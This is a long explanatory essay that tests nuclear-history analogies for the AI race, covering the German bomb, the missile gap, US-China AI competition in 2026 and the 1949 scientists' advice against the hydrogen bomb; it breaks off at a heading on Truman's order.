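# Nuclear arms race analogies for AI development: Project Sundial, the retirement plans of nuclear strategists, and the limits of the comparison

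## The two races, and how an argument from history works

A nuclear analogy for artificial intelligence (AI) uses an episode from the history of nuclear weapons to argue for a conclusion about how people will build, use or control AI. Such arguments are common in government documents, policy papers and the press. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that analysts have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, and she judges that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed. People use this comparison to argue for opposite policies. A US congressional commission recommended in 2024 that the country race for advanced AI with a program like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Those who want international controls on AI point instead to the treaty against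 the spread of nuclear weapons and to the International Atomic Energy Agency. If the same history can support both racing and restraint, a general likeness between the two technologies is weak evidence for either, and the argument has to rest on the details of each episode.

An arms race is a competition in which each side builds weapons mainly because it believes the other is building them. That belief may be false, and each side may also have other motives, such as money, prestige or the desire to keep a laboratory in business.

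### Nuclear weapons and their scale

A fission weapon gets its energy by splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms, uranium or plutonium. A fusion weapon, also called a hydrogen bomb or thermonuclear weapon, gets much of its energy by joining the nuclei of light atoms, forms of hydrogen. Fusion needs such extreme conditions that a fission bomb has to set it off. In the 1940s, the scientists thinking about such a weapon called it "the Super". Its explosive power made it a new political problem. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) recounts that even before the first atomic bomb was ready, American scientists reasoned that a Super could be a thousand times as powerful as the weapons they were then building.

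Engineers measure that power by yield, the energy a weapon releases, and express it as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT, a megaton a million tons and a gigaton a billion. The yields below are Wellerstein's, and the figures in the last column come from simple division.

| Weapon or test | Year | Yield | Multiple of Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|
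| Hiroshima bomb | 1945 | 15 kilotons | 1 |
| Nagasaki bomb | 1945 | 20 kilotons | 1.3 |
| First hydrogen bomb test (US) | 1952 | about 10 megatons | about 670 |
| Castle Bravo test (US) | 1954 | 15 megatons | 1,000 |
| Tsar Bomba test (Soviet) | 1961 | 50 megatons | about 3,300 |
| B83, the largest US bomb in service in 2021 | – | 1.2 megatons | 80 |
| Sundial (US proposal, never built) | 1954 | 10,000 megatons | about 670,000 |

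Damage grows more slowly than yield. The radius of a given level of blast grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful reaches about ten times as far and covers about a hundred times the area. Wellerstein writes that a 20-kiloton bomb could devastate the downtown of a large American city, while a 10-megaton bomb could subject more than a thousand square miles to crushing blast and searing heat.

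The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The Americans tested their first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of about half a megaton that drew partly on fusion in 1953, and a megaton-range weapon in 1955. Soviet scientists had received espionage reports on the early American work, though Wellerstein thinks their eventual design was their own. Both governments agreed to a voluntary halt in testing at the end of 1958. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, abandoned it in 1961, and in 1963 the two countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere.

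### The American institutions

From 1947, a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), ran nuclear weapons development in the United States. Congress had created it to take over the work from the Army, which had directed the Manhattan Project. The AEC developed weapons for the armed forces, which could issue a military requirement, a formal statement that they needed a weapon with given properties. The AEC's laboratories would then work on a design. A laboratory could also propose a design to a military service that might want it. The General Advisory Committee (GAC), a panel of scientists, advised the AEC on scientific questions. Its first chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime bomb laboratory. The commissioners and the president decided whether to follow the GAC's recommendations.

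That wartime laboratory was Los Alamos, in New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs and the first hydrogen bombs. Edward Teller, the physicist who had pressed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, campaigned for a second weapons laboratory, and in 1952 the AEC opened one at Livermore, California. The two laboratories competed for designs, tests and money. As the newcomer, Livermore had reason to propose things that Los Alamos was not already doing.

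Strategic Air Command (SAC) was the part of the US Air Force that would have carried out a nuclear attack, at first by bomber and later also by long-range missile. Civilian economists, mathematicians and physicists employed by the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California, did much of the thinking about how a nuclear war might begin and how to deter one. RAND started in 1946 as a military research project inside an aircraft company and became an independent nonprofit two years later, with the Air Force as its main client.

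### The AI race in late 2026

Private companies, not government agencies, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. In the United States OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, and Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also compete. Their Chinese rivals, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, are large technology firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Across dozens of tests the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI. The companies want customers and revenue, and their governments want the economic and military advantages they expect from a lead. Some of the people involved also expect superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every domain.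 In November Meta's chief AI officer wrote that it "is arriving". He meant the word in that sense, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* pointed out, whereas the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that, according to the White House, Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to the administration's usage in September.

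American officials speak openly of a race. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, has argued that with a lead of only six to nine months over China "every month counts". On November 20, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also reported an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. At the summit, Trump claimed world leadership in AI and rejected any global regulation of it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*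 reports that Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control. The officials in these reports say "race" or "lead", and commentators add the word "arms". Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) discusses how similar "the AI and nuclear arms races" are, while Liu and Widder (2026) use the phrase in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* to dispute it.

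The contest partly fits the definition of an arms race. A common American argument against slowing down is that China would not slow down too, which is arms race reasoning. Something similar happens between the companies. On November 30, 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that Congress consider mandatory audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued on the same day for shared limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. Both proposals would also bind rivals, so the proposals themselves don't establish whether the firms are afraid to stop alone or want to burden smaller competitors. Sacks alleged the second motive when he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture."

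In other respects the comparison is weaker. A company with paying customers has reason to improve its product whether or not China is building anything, whereas hydrogen bombs were never sold to the public. People also use talk of a race for other purposes. Semafor reported that in March 2025 OpenAI cited Chinese competition when it asked the Trump administration to let American firms train models on copyrighted material. Liu and Widder describe a loop in which claims about an AI race justify spending and export restrictions, which people then cite as proof of the race. Their evidence is a comparison of how US officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed a model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. This is good evidence about the political effects of race talk but weaker evidence about why the laboratories build AI, since a race can be both real and useful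 to its promoters.

### How an argument by analogy works

An argument by analogy has a source, the known case, and a target, the case one wants to reason about. For nuclear analogies the source is an episode such as the hydrogen bomb decision and the target is AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the form in three steps:

1. The source is similar to the target in certain known respects.
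2. The source has some further feature.
3. Therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it.

The conclusion never follows with certainty, and bad arguments can take this form as easily as good ones. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid used it to argue that there may be life on other planets. Like the Earth, they orbit the sun, take their light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Since the Earth has living creatures, Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that the other planets do too. But Jupiter has all these features, and they don't make it habitable. A single similarity that bears on the cause of life, such as liquid water at the surface, would have been stronger evidence than all of Reid's together.

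Nobody can therefore grade an analogy by counting similarities for it and differences against it, because Reid would then get credit for each irrelevant likeness. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a stricter standard in 1966. The features that the source and target share must be causally connected to the inferred feature, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection.

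Hesse's causal condition is reasonable for arguments from history, although critics find it too strict and have a good counterexample. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its color, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracts the fluid, so he guessed that it would also attract lightning. He was right, even though he knew of no cause that tied the twelve properties to the thirteenth. But Franklin could test his guess, and he ended his list with the words "Let the experiment be made". Nobody can rerun the Cold War, and a government that bases its AI policy on a nuclear precedent may learn whether the precedent held only when it is too late to choose another policy.

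The Stanford Encyclopedia entry distinguishes arguments that make a claim more probable from those that only show it is worth taking seriously. A single precedent usually does only the latter. If a government once overruled its scientists on a dangerous weapon, then it can happen, and people who plan for AI should allow for it, but they can't infer from one case how often it will happen.

In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) gives a current example that makes a stronger claim. He asks why scientists such as Teller, Oppenheimer and Leo Szilard kept building the atomic bomb when they knew what it could do. He finds reasons in Richard Rhodes's history of the project that sound much like those AI developers give today, and concludes that superintelligence, if it is feasible, will very probably be built. This is the right form for an argument from history, because it names a cause,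 the builders' reasons, and asserts that the same cause operates in AI. Its strength depends on whether those reasons led the physicists to build the bomb or only eased their minds afterward, and on whether they motivate people at the AI companies now. Tallarita acknowledges that some things are different this time.

Any nuclear episode that someone offers as a guide to AI therefore has to face three questions:

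- **What happened?** Historians have documents for some of the episodes, while others circulate mainly as anecdotes, and if the event did not take place as told there is no source to reason from.
- **What lesson do people draw for AI, and who draws it?** One episode can yield several lessons, and they need not stand or fall together.
- **Does the cause of the outcome exist in AI?** This is the hardest to answer, since the cause of a historical event is itself an inference, and historians may disagree about it.

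A difference between bombs and AI weakens a lesson from the nuclear arms race only if it affects the cause the lesson depends on. A bomb is a metal object and an AI model is software. This difference matters little to a lesson about fear of a rival, but a great deal to one about inspectors who count warheads.

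## Races against rivals who were not running: the German bomb and the missile gap

People who urge the United States to race for advanced AI usually cite a rival. Twice in the nuclear age, Americans raced for the same reason and misjudged the rival. They began work on the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would have it first, and they expanded their missile programs in the late 1950s because they believed the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield 2022) compares these cases as a warning to people who work on AI. A race against a rival who is not running, or is far behind, can be called a mistaken race. The term fits the German case well but the Soviet case only in part, because the Soviets were building missiles, though fewer than the Americans feared and mostly of another kind.

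### The German bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. A neutron that struck one nucleus might release more neutrons, which would strike other nuclei and multiply the energy. He saw that this could be used in weapons and kept the idea secret for six years. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus, which made a chain reaction look possible, and Szilard feared that Hitler's physicists would reach the same conclusion. On August 2, 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped to write. The letter warned of a new type of bomb but asked for much less than the Manhattan Project: a link between the government and the physicists, a supply of uranium, and money for laboratory work. Roosevelt approved a serious program in October 1941.

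Fear of a German bomb peaked in the summer of 1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they would probably be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence from Germany, but assumed that German physicists were as able as his own colleagues and had started earlier. The assumption was reasonable, and it also helped his case for a larger American effort.

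By then Germany had turned away from building a bomb. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) traces the decision to December 1941, when the war in Russia was going badly and Germany ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for use in the war. The army's ordnance office, which had run the uranium research since 1939, gave it back to a civilian research council. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the munitions minister, became convinced that pursuing a bomb was futile and put his resources into the V-2 rocket. Belfield adds that Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, and that Germany needed the materials and labor for other weapons. Germany spent an estimated 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war, or about $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, while the Manhattan Project cost $2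 billion.

Historians disagree about how hard the German scientists tried. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, holds that they worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues reply that nobody in the German project ever worked out how a bomb would function, which Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had done in Birmingham within a few days in 1940. In their view, the German bomb program never started. Neither side believes that Germany made the industrial effort a bomb required. Popp and colleagues calculate that a large project begun by about mid-1940 might have given Germany a few plutonium bombs by 1944, though they think success would have been unlikely even then. Szilard's fear was therefore sound when he acted on it, but it was out of date by the summer of 1942, just when the Americans moved from research to production.

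The Allies learned this slowly, though much of the early evidence was in print. German physicists published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, and a crash program would have needed many of the same people. Peierls read the German journals for the British and found no sign of such a program. British intelligence, which also had a spy in German scientific publishing, had concluded by the end of 1943 that the project was going nowhere. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, would not accept this as final. He wrote in January 1944 that reports of German uranium stocks, and the early interest of German scientists, had to be accounted for first. That March, Oppenheimer read a German paper that suggested its authors were far behind, but he warned that their ignorance might be feigned.

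In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson said that the United States was probably in a serious race with Germany. In June he told members of Congress that it *had been* in one. That November Samuel Goudsmit, whose team of scientists and intelligence officers followed the Allied armies into Europe, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon, and he confirmed this the next spring. According to Time, he told a Senate hearing that the leading German physicists had thought such weapons were "a hundred years away."

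Groves had set a standard of proof that only the conquest of Germany could meet. Nobody can prove that a hidden program does not exist, and a German bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one seemed to justify going on. That reasoning is defensible for Hitler in 1944, but it meant that evidence that Germany was not building a bomb could do almost nothing to slow the American program.

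### Why the work went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British delegation, was the only scientist to leave the project once the German threat had gone. *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005) quotes his reason for joining: he had persuaded himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany from using one, and he never imagined that they would use it themselves. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing much of the fighting against Germany. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he asked to go home.

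The security chief at Los Alamos then produced a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily refuted it, since the agents had invented conversations on dates he could check. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

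Rotblat also asked why the others stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations would come true. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work and left others to decide how it would be used. This is one man's account, written forty years later, and Groves may have phrased his remark more carefully than Rotblat remembered. But the account fits the course of events, since the project began out of fear of Germany and by 1944 the people in it had enough other reasons to finish.

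### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) could carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States in about half an hour. The Soviets tested one successfully in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. American agencies then had to estimate how many ICBMs the Soviets would deploy. They did so in National Intelligence Estimates, joint papers in which a dissenting agency could put its own figure in a footnote.

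Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was a young economist at RAND in the summer of 1958, which he remembered as the peak of the alarm. According to his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, as quoted by Belfield, the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, perhaps by 1959, and thousands later in the decade. RAND's analysts feared that so many missiles could destroy SAC's bombers on the ground and leave the country unable to strike back. They worked day and night on how to prevent this, and Ellsberg and a colleague did not even join the retirement plan. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had organized the mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June.

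The declassified figures show how the estimates fell. Most come from a CIA history, Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap* (2011), but the September 1961 figures come from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). All the figures count launchers except those of August 1960, which count missiles.

| Date of estimate | Whose figure | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1963 |
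|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Joint estimate | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | Director of Central Intelligence | – | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | – | 700 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | – | 200 |
| June 1961 | Joint estimate | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
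| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| Later CIA count | – | 4 | 91 |

The analysts were nearly right about the missile itself but wrong about what the Soviets meant to do with it. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts correctly estimated that the missile weighed about 500,000 pounds and its warhead about 6,000 pounds. The analysts saw repeated tests and assumed that a large force would follow. But the missile was huge, and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. In about 1958 the Soviet leaders had apparently decided to deploy only a few and go ahead with a smaller successor.

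There were early signs that the missile gap might not exist. The panel had expected the Soviets to make 30 to 40 test firings by August 1959, but they had made 25, so it called their pace "deliberate." A CIA analyst estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require up to half a million construction workers, and nobody could find them. By April 1960 an interagency group had checked about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed one, the test range. The Air Force replied that the agencies were missing the evidence, much as Groves had argued about Germany. This had some basis, because American spy planes had never covered large parts of the Soviet Union.

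Money and politics also influenced the estimates. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes of August 1960 supported the short-term interests of the services that wrote them. The Air Force, which operated the bombers and most of the missiles, had the highest figure for mid-1963 in every estimate. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, had the lowest. Their figures were also the closest to the truth, but their rivalry with the Air Force may have helped them get there. A National Security Agency official recalled in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that the press was crediting the Soviets with hundreds of operational launchers, and John Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

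Satellite photographs settled the dispute. The Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, which ended those flights over their territory. In August a satellite returned the first usable film, and coverage improved through the following summer. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, called the missile gap a hoax that Khrushchev encouraged. On September 21, 1961, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

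Belfield, following Ellsberg, dates the news to the estimate of June 7, 1961, and says it put the number of Soviet ICBMs at four. In the declassified record, the June estimate was still 50 to 100, which a State Department record from later that year describes as "probably too high". Four is the number the CIA settled on in retrospect. The September range does allow for it, since the low end was based on the assumption that the Soviets could fire from only a few launchers. Ellsberg's main point, that the missile gap favored the United States, still holds, because by his count the United States then had about forty ICBMs.

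### How RAND and the Air Force took the news

Ellsberg wrote that the new number invalidated virtually every classified study he had read or worked on for years, and that he and his colleagues at RAND had been "working conscientiously, obsessively, on a wrong problem". The Air Force did not accept the number. Its intelligence chief still estimated that the Soviets had about 50 launchers and saw a serious threat to the nuclear forces based in the United States. General Thomas Power, who commanded the Air Force's SAC, had been saying in public that the Soviets could destroy those forces. The American buildup continued, as Belfield acknowledged when a reader raised the point about stopping.

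Ellsberg also concluded that the Soviets had passed up their one chance at a disarming first strike and so could not be bent on conquest as Hitler had been. The documents give this less support. The agencies attributed the low number of ICBMs mainly to a cumbersome missile, and they still believed that Moscow wanted several hundred as soon as practicable. They also found 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. The Soviets had been building these quickly, against targets that RAND was not watching. With good photographs, the agencies could now predict the growth of the Soviet program quite well. They forecast 75 to 125 ICBM launchers for mid-1963, and the later count was 91.

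The missile gap's effect on the American side is also easy to overstate. Fear of a gap can't have started the American ICBM program, because the Americans attempted their first ICBM test in June 1957, two months before the first successful Soviet test. But it did help speed up the buildup. Belfield thinks it plausible that the scare brought the buildup forward by about five years. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reports that the Soviet successes of 1957 led Washington to start or accelerate about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once.

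### The lessons Belfield draws

Belfield draws three lessons from these cases. Experts should be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they call for a sprint. They should be wary when someone stresses secrecy. And they should not give up their influence too easily, since governments need them to argue for a crash program and to staff it.

Readers of the essay raised good objections to the first lesson. One pointed out that the physicists of 1939 had to weigh the chance of a Nazi monopoly on the bomb, and that with so much at stake, doubt was no reason to wait. Belfield agreed that their choice was defensible at the time. Another noted that he had picked two cases of overestimation, although he also mentions an underestimate. Americans had expected the Soviets to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, and they took four years. Belfield answered that he meant to tell a cautionary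 tale, not to say which mistake is more common, and two cases can't support more than that. They are better evidence about stopping a program than about starting one. In 1944 and again in 1961, people who could have acted on the truth learned it, and the programs went on. As one reader observed, Rotblat had no special information, so his colleagues at Los Alamos could have known what he knew.

The record strongly supports the lesson about secrecy, with one complication. The Air Force kept its list of suspected launch sites to itself until the chairman of an interagency committee, himself an Air Force colonel, demanded it in writing. Once others could examine the list, almost nothing on it held up. But Soviet secrecy had made the wild estimates possible, and the satellites that corrected them were also highly secret. A careful official should distrust an alarming claim when other informed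 people are not allowed to check the evidence.

A reader objected that the scientists had used their influence very effectively, but in the service of a false belief. Belfield replied that they could still have left when the belief proved false. Rotblat did leave, and the project did not slow down. But he left alone and security officers kept his resignation quiet, so his case is weak evidence of what open departures by a dozen leading physicists might have done.

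### Is China close, and is it racing?

Americans who think about AI worry about China as their rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States has to build human-level AI before China does. Calls for a national AI project rest on similar reasoning. Applying Belfield's first lesson here means answering both how close China is in capability and whether it is trying to build superintelligence, two questions that people often conflate.

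Capability is much easier to observe than it was in 1958, because Chinese companies sell their models or give them away, and anyone can test them. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese models lag by six and a half months, close to the six to nine months that David Sacks gave when he wanted the country to hurry. So an outside organization and an official with a reason to sound the alarm roughly agree, whereas the CIA and the Air Force were far apart on how many missiles the Soviets would have by 1963. Many of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, so open-weight models as a group probably trail by a similar margin. Sacks and 80,000 Hours both put the United States ahead, so by this measure there is no AI gap of the kind Kennedy campaigned on, but the lead is short compared with the four years the Americans had with the atomic bomb.

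Test scores are limited evidence because they cover only the models that companies release, and because developers can train a model to do well on a popular test. One of Belfield's readers suggested that claims of superiority may be harder to verify for software than for weapons.

The missile gap shows that knowing what a rival can build does not settle what it plans to build. American analysts knew what the Soviet missile could do but overestimated how many the Soviets would deploy. Like a successful missile test, a Chinese AI model's high benchmark scores show ability, but they are weak evidence of a plan to build superintelligence.

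There is direct evidence that Chinese companies plan to build superintelligence. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, named it as the ultimate goal of his company's work on AI. The Chinese government has published different priorities. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI, but none for superintelligence, and at the Shenzhen summit Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control. Public statements like these are easy to make and can be misleading. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force, and a government racing in secret would have reason to play down its effort.

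Computing power should be better evidence, since a country racing to build advanced AI would need a lot of it, and China has far less than the United States. But American export restrictions keep the best chips out of China, so the shortage may reflect the restrictions more than a lack of ambition. The Soviet Union's four ICBMs were ambiguous in the same way. Ellsberg attributed the small number to restraint, and the intelligence agencies attributed it to an awkward missile design. Chinese firms also publish their models and methods, much as German physicists published papers in the 1940s. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power would probably forbid this. But publishing also has a commercial explanation, because a company that is behind can win users by giving its product away.

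People who believe there is a race stress the small gap and the companies' ambitions. Those who doubt it point to Beijing's emphasis on adoption, and some, like Liu and Widder, point to the political uses of race talk. The available evidence is consistent with Chinese companies chasing the frontier without a state crash program. It doesn't rule out such a program, which Beijing might not announce.

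Belfield lists signs that would help detect such a change: leading researchers who stop publishing, shifts in government spending, and the location and use of computing power. These are worth watching, but they may give less notice than the satellites did. In 1961 the American agencies assumed that even a faster Soviet program would need about 18 months to make a launch site operational, and they expected to see major construction during that time. A government that redirected an existing data center to a secret training run would not need to build anything new.

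## The hydrogen bomb decision of 1949 and 1950: scientists advise restraint and are overruled

In September 1949 an American plane over the North Pacific picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic bomb, tested that August, so the United States clearly had a competitor. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, whether to respond with a crash program for the hydrogen bomb. All eight members who attended advised against it. Three months later President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. In 2026 employees and heads of AI companies asked for help slowing their own field, and President Trump refused a slowdown.

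### The push for a crash program

Hardly anyone was working on the hydrogen bomb, or Super, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein 1989), a history based largely on the participants' letters and diaries, cites Teller's count that three senior physicists did a combined total of about eleven months of work on it from 1947 to 1949. On August 23, 1949, Teller put the Super last on a list of topics for a meeting at Los Alamos. Physicists had repeatedly predicted a Soviet atomic bomb about five years after Hiroshima. The test came only a year earlier than that, but it still shocked Washington. Under Secretary of State James Webb told the Cabinet that the country was now "in a straight race with the Russians."

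On October 5 Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, proposed an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Ernest Lawrence and two Berkeley colleagues, the physicist Luis Alvarez and the chemist Wendell Latimer, had reached the same idea on their own. Lawrence and Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the Soviets might be ahead. They inferred this from the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza's expertise in the light elements, and from the view that a country unable to match American production of atomic bombs had every incentive to go straight to the next weapon. Arthur Compton had reasoned similarly about German physicists in 1942. Within a week McMahon passed the warning on to the AEC. Teller wrote to colleagues at Los Alamos that if the Soviets demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless."

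Some scientists changed their positions on the Super more than once. Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi had supported it during the war, turned against it in late 1945 and accepted modest work on it from 1947. On October 21, 1949, Oppenheimer still thought it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, though he objected to treating it as the way to save the country. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a member of the GAC, had already told him that the bomb would be built "over my dead body." On October 30, Oppenheimer signed a statement that the Super should never be produced, and he later emphasized Conant's influence on him.

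### What the committee advised

The AEC had asked the GAC whether the United States would use a Super if it had one, and whether one was worth 2, 5 or 50 existing bombs. The military officers at the meeting of October 28 to 30 had not settled these questions, and General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the weapon's main value was psychological.

The members supported other work on nuclear weapons. In its report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended urgent studies of how to produce more uranium and plutonium, more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield, and continued work on the booster, a fission bomb that burns a little fusion fuel to raise its efficiency. But no member would endorse a high-priority program for the Super. Six of them, including Conant, Oppenheimer and Caltech president Lee DuBridge, wanted the country to renounce it unconditionally.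 In a separate statement, Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed that the president declare the program wrong and invite other nations to join a pledge not to build such weapons. Historians call this the minority report, but Fermi and Rabi also opposed the Super and used harsher language than the majority, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light."

### Technical, strategic and moral grounds

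On the technical side, the committee argued that only a full test could show whether a design worked. The Super would also need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen made in reactors that could otherwise make plutonium for ordinary bombs. That December, DuBridge calculated that thirty atomic bombs could do as much damage to any realistic target as one Super, which would use up the material and reactor time for eight atomic bombs. Allowing for other costs, he thought the Super would be two or three times cheaper for the area destroyed, too small a gain to justify the effort. The Joint Chiefs expected it to be more efficient than that, and thought that $100 million to $200 million would be enough to find out whether it could work.

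These doubts were not enough to justify renouncing the weapon, because the committee itself estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing it within five years. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the members had based their recommendation on the belief that the existence of such weapons would be a disadvantage to the United States, not on feasibility.

Strauss put the strategic case for the Super in three written questions to his fellow commissioner Henry Smyth, a physicist. Smyth answered yes to the first two, whether the Soviets could build one and whether they might try. The third was whether the United States could then afford not to have one. Smyth answered, "I don't know," and asked whether the country could afford the international situation it had helped to create. Strauss's conclusion that the United States needed the Super also depends on the premise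 that a Soviet Super would give Moscow an advantage that American atomic bombs could not offset. The Joint Chiefs called a Soviet monopoly "intolerable," and the chemist Harold Urey predicted an ultimatum to surrender. The six members of the majority rejected the premise, writing that if the Soviets used a Super, retaliation with the existing stockpile would be about as effective as retaliation with another Super. They also thought that American work on the bomb would not deter the Soviets from building their own.

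Galison and Bernstein identify a weakness in the committee's reasoning. Fermi and Rabi agreed that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, but they made renunciation depend on a Soviet pledge, which implied that the United States would need the Super if the Soviets built one. They did not explain why, and the majority did not challenge them. Neither group explained why members who had supported slow work on the Super since 1947 now wanted none.

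Supporters of the bomb also argued that the Soviets would not keep a promise. Karl Compton, a former president of MIT who advised the Defense Department, told Truman that abstaining without inspection would be foolish. Fermi and Rabi had argued that nobody could develop a Super without testing it, and that the United States could probably detect a test from a distance, as it had just done with the Soviet atomic bomb. The majority relied on setting an example and had no such answer to the objection. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

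The majority's moral argument went roughly like this:

1. The reason to build a Super is to destroy a vast area with a single bomb.
2. A bomb that does this cannot be confined to military targets, so using it means deciding to kill a vast number of civilians.
3. The design has no upper limit, because more fuel makes a bigger explosion, so it might become a weapon of genocide.
4. These dangers outweigh any military advantage, and the United States should not create the weapon.

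McMahon attacked the second step. He saw no moral difference between one Super that scorched a thousand square miles and 143 atomic bombs that destroyed the same area, and he pointed out that ordinary bombing had already killed more people in Hamburg and Tokyo than the atomic bomb had at Hiroshima. The Joint Chiefs added that they did not intend to destroy large cities for their own sake. McMahon's reply is strong against anyone who accepted atomic attacks on cities, as the country's war plans did. DuBridge conceded much of it, but wrote that one need not think the atomic bomb moral to believe that a great step toward weapons of terror would make the country's moral position worse. McMahon did not answer the third step, which concerned bombs much larger than the one in his comparison. *In Search of a Bigger Boom* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that five years later Teller proposed a bomb of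 10,000 megatons, although Rabi thought the talk of it was an advertising stunt.

### Truman's order

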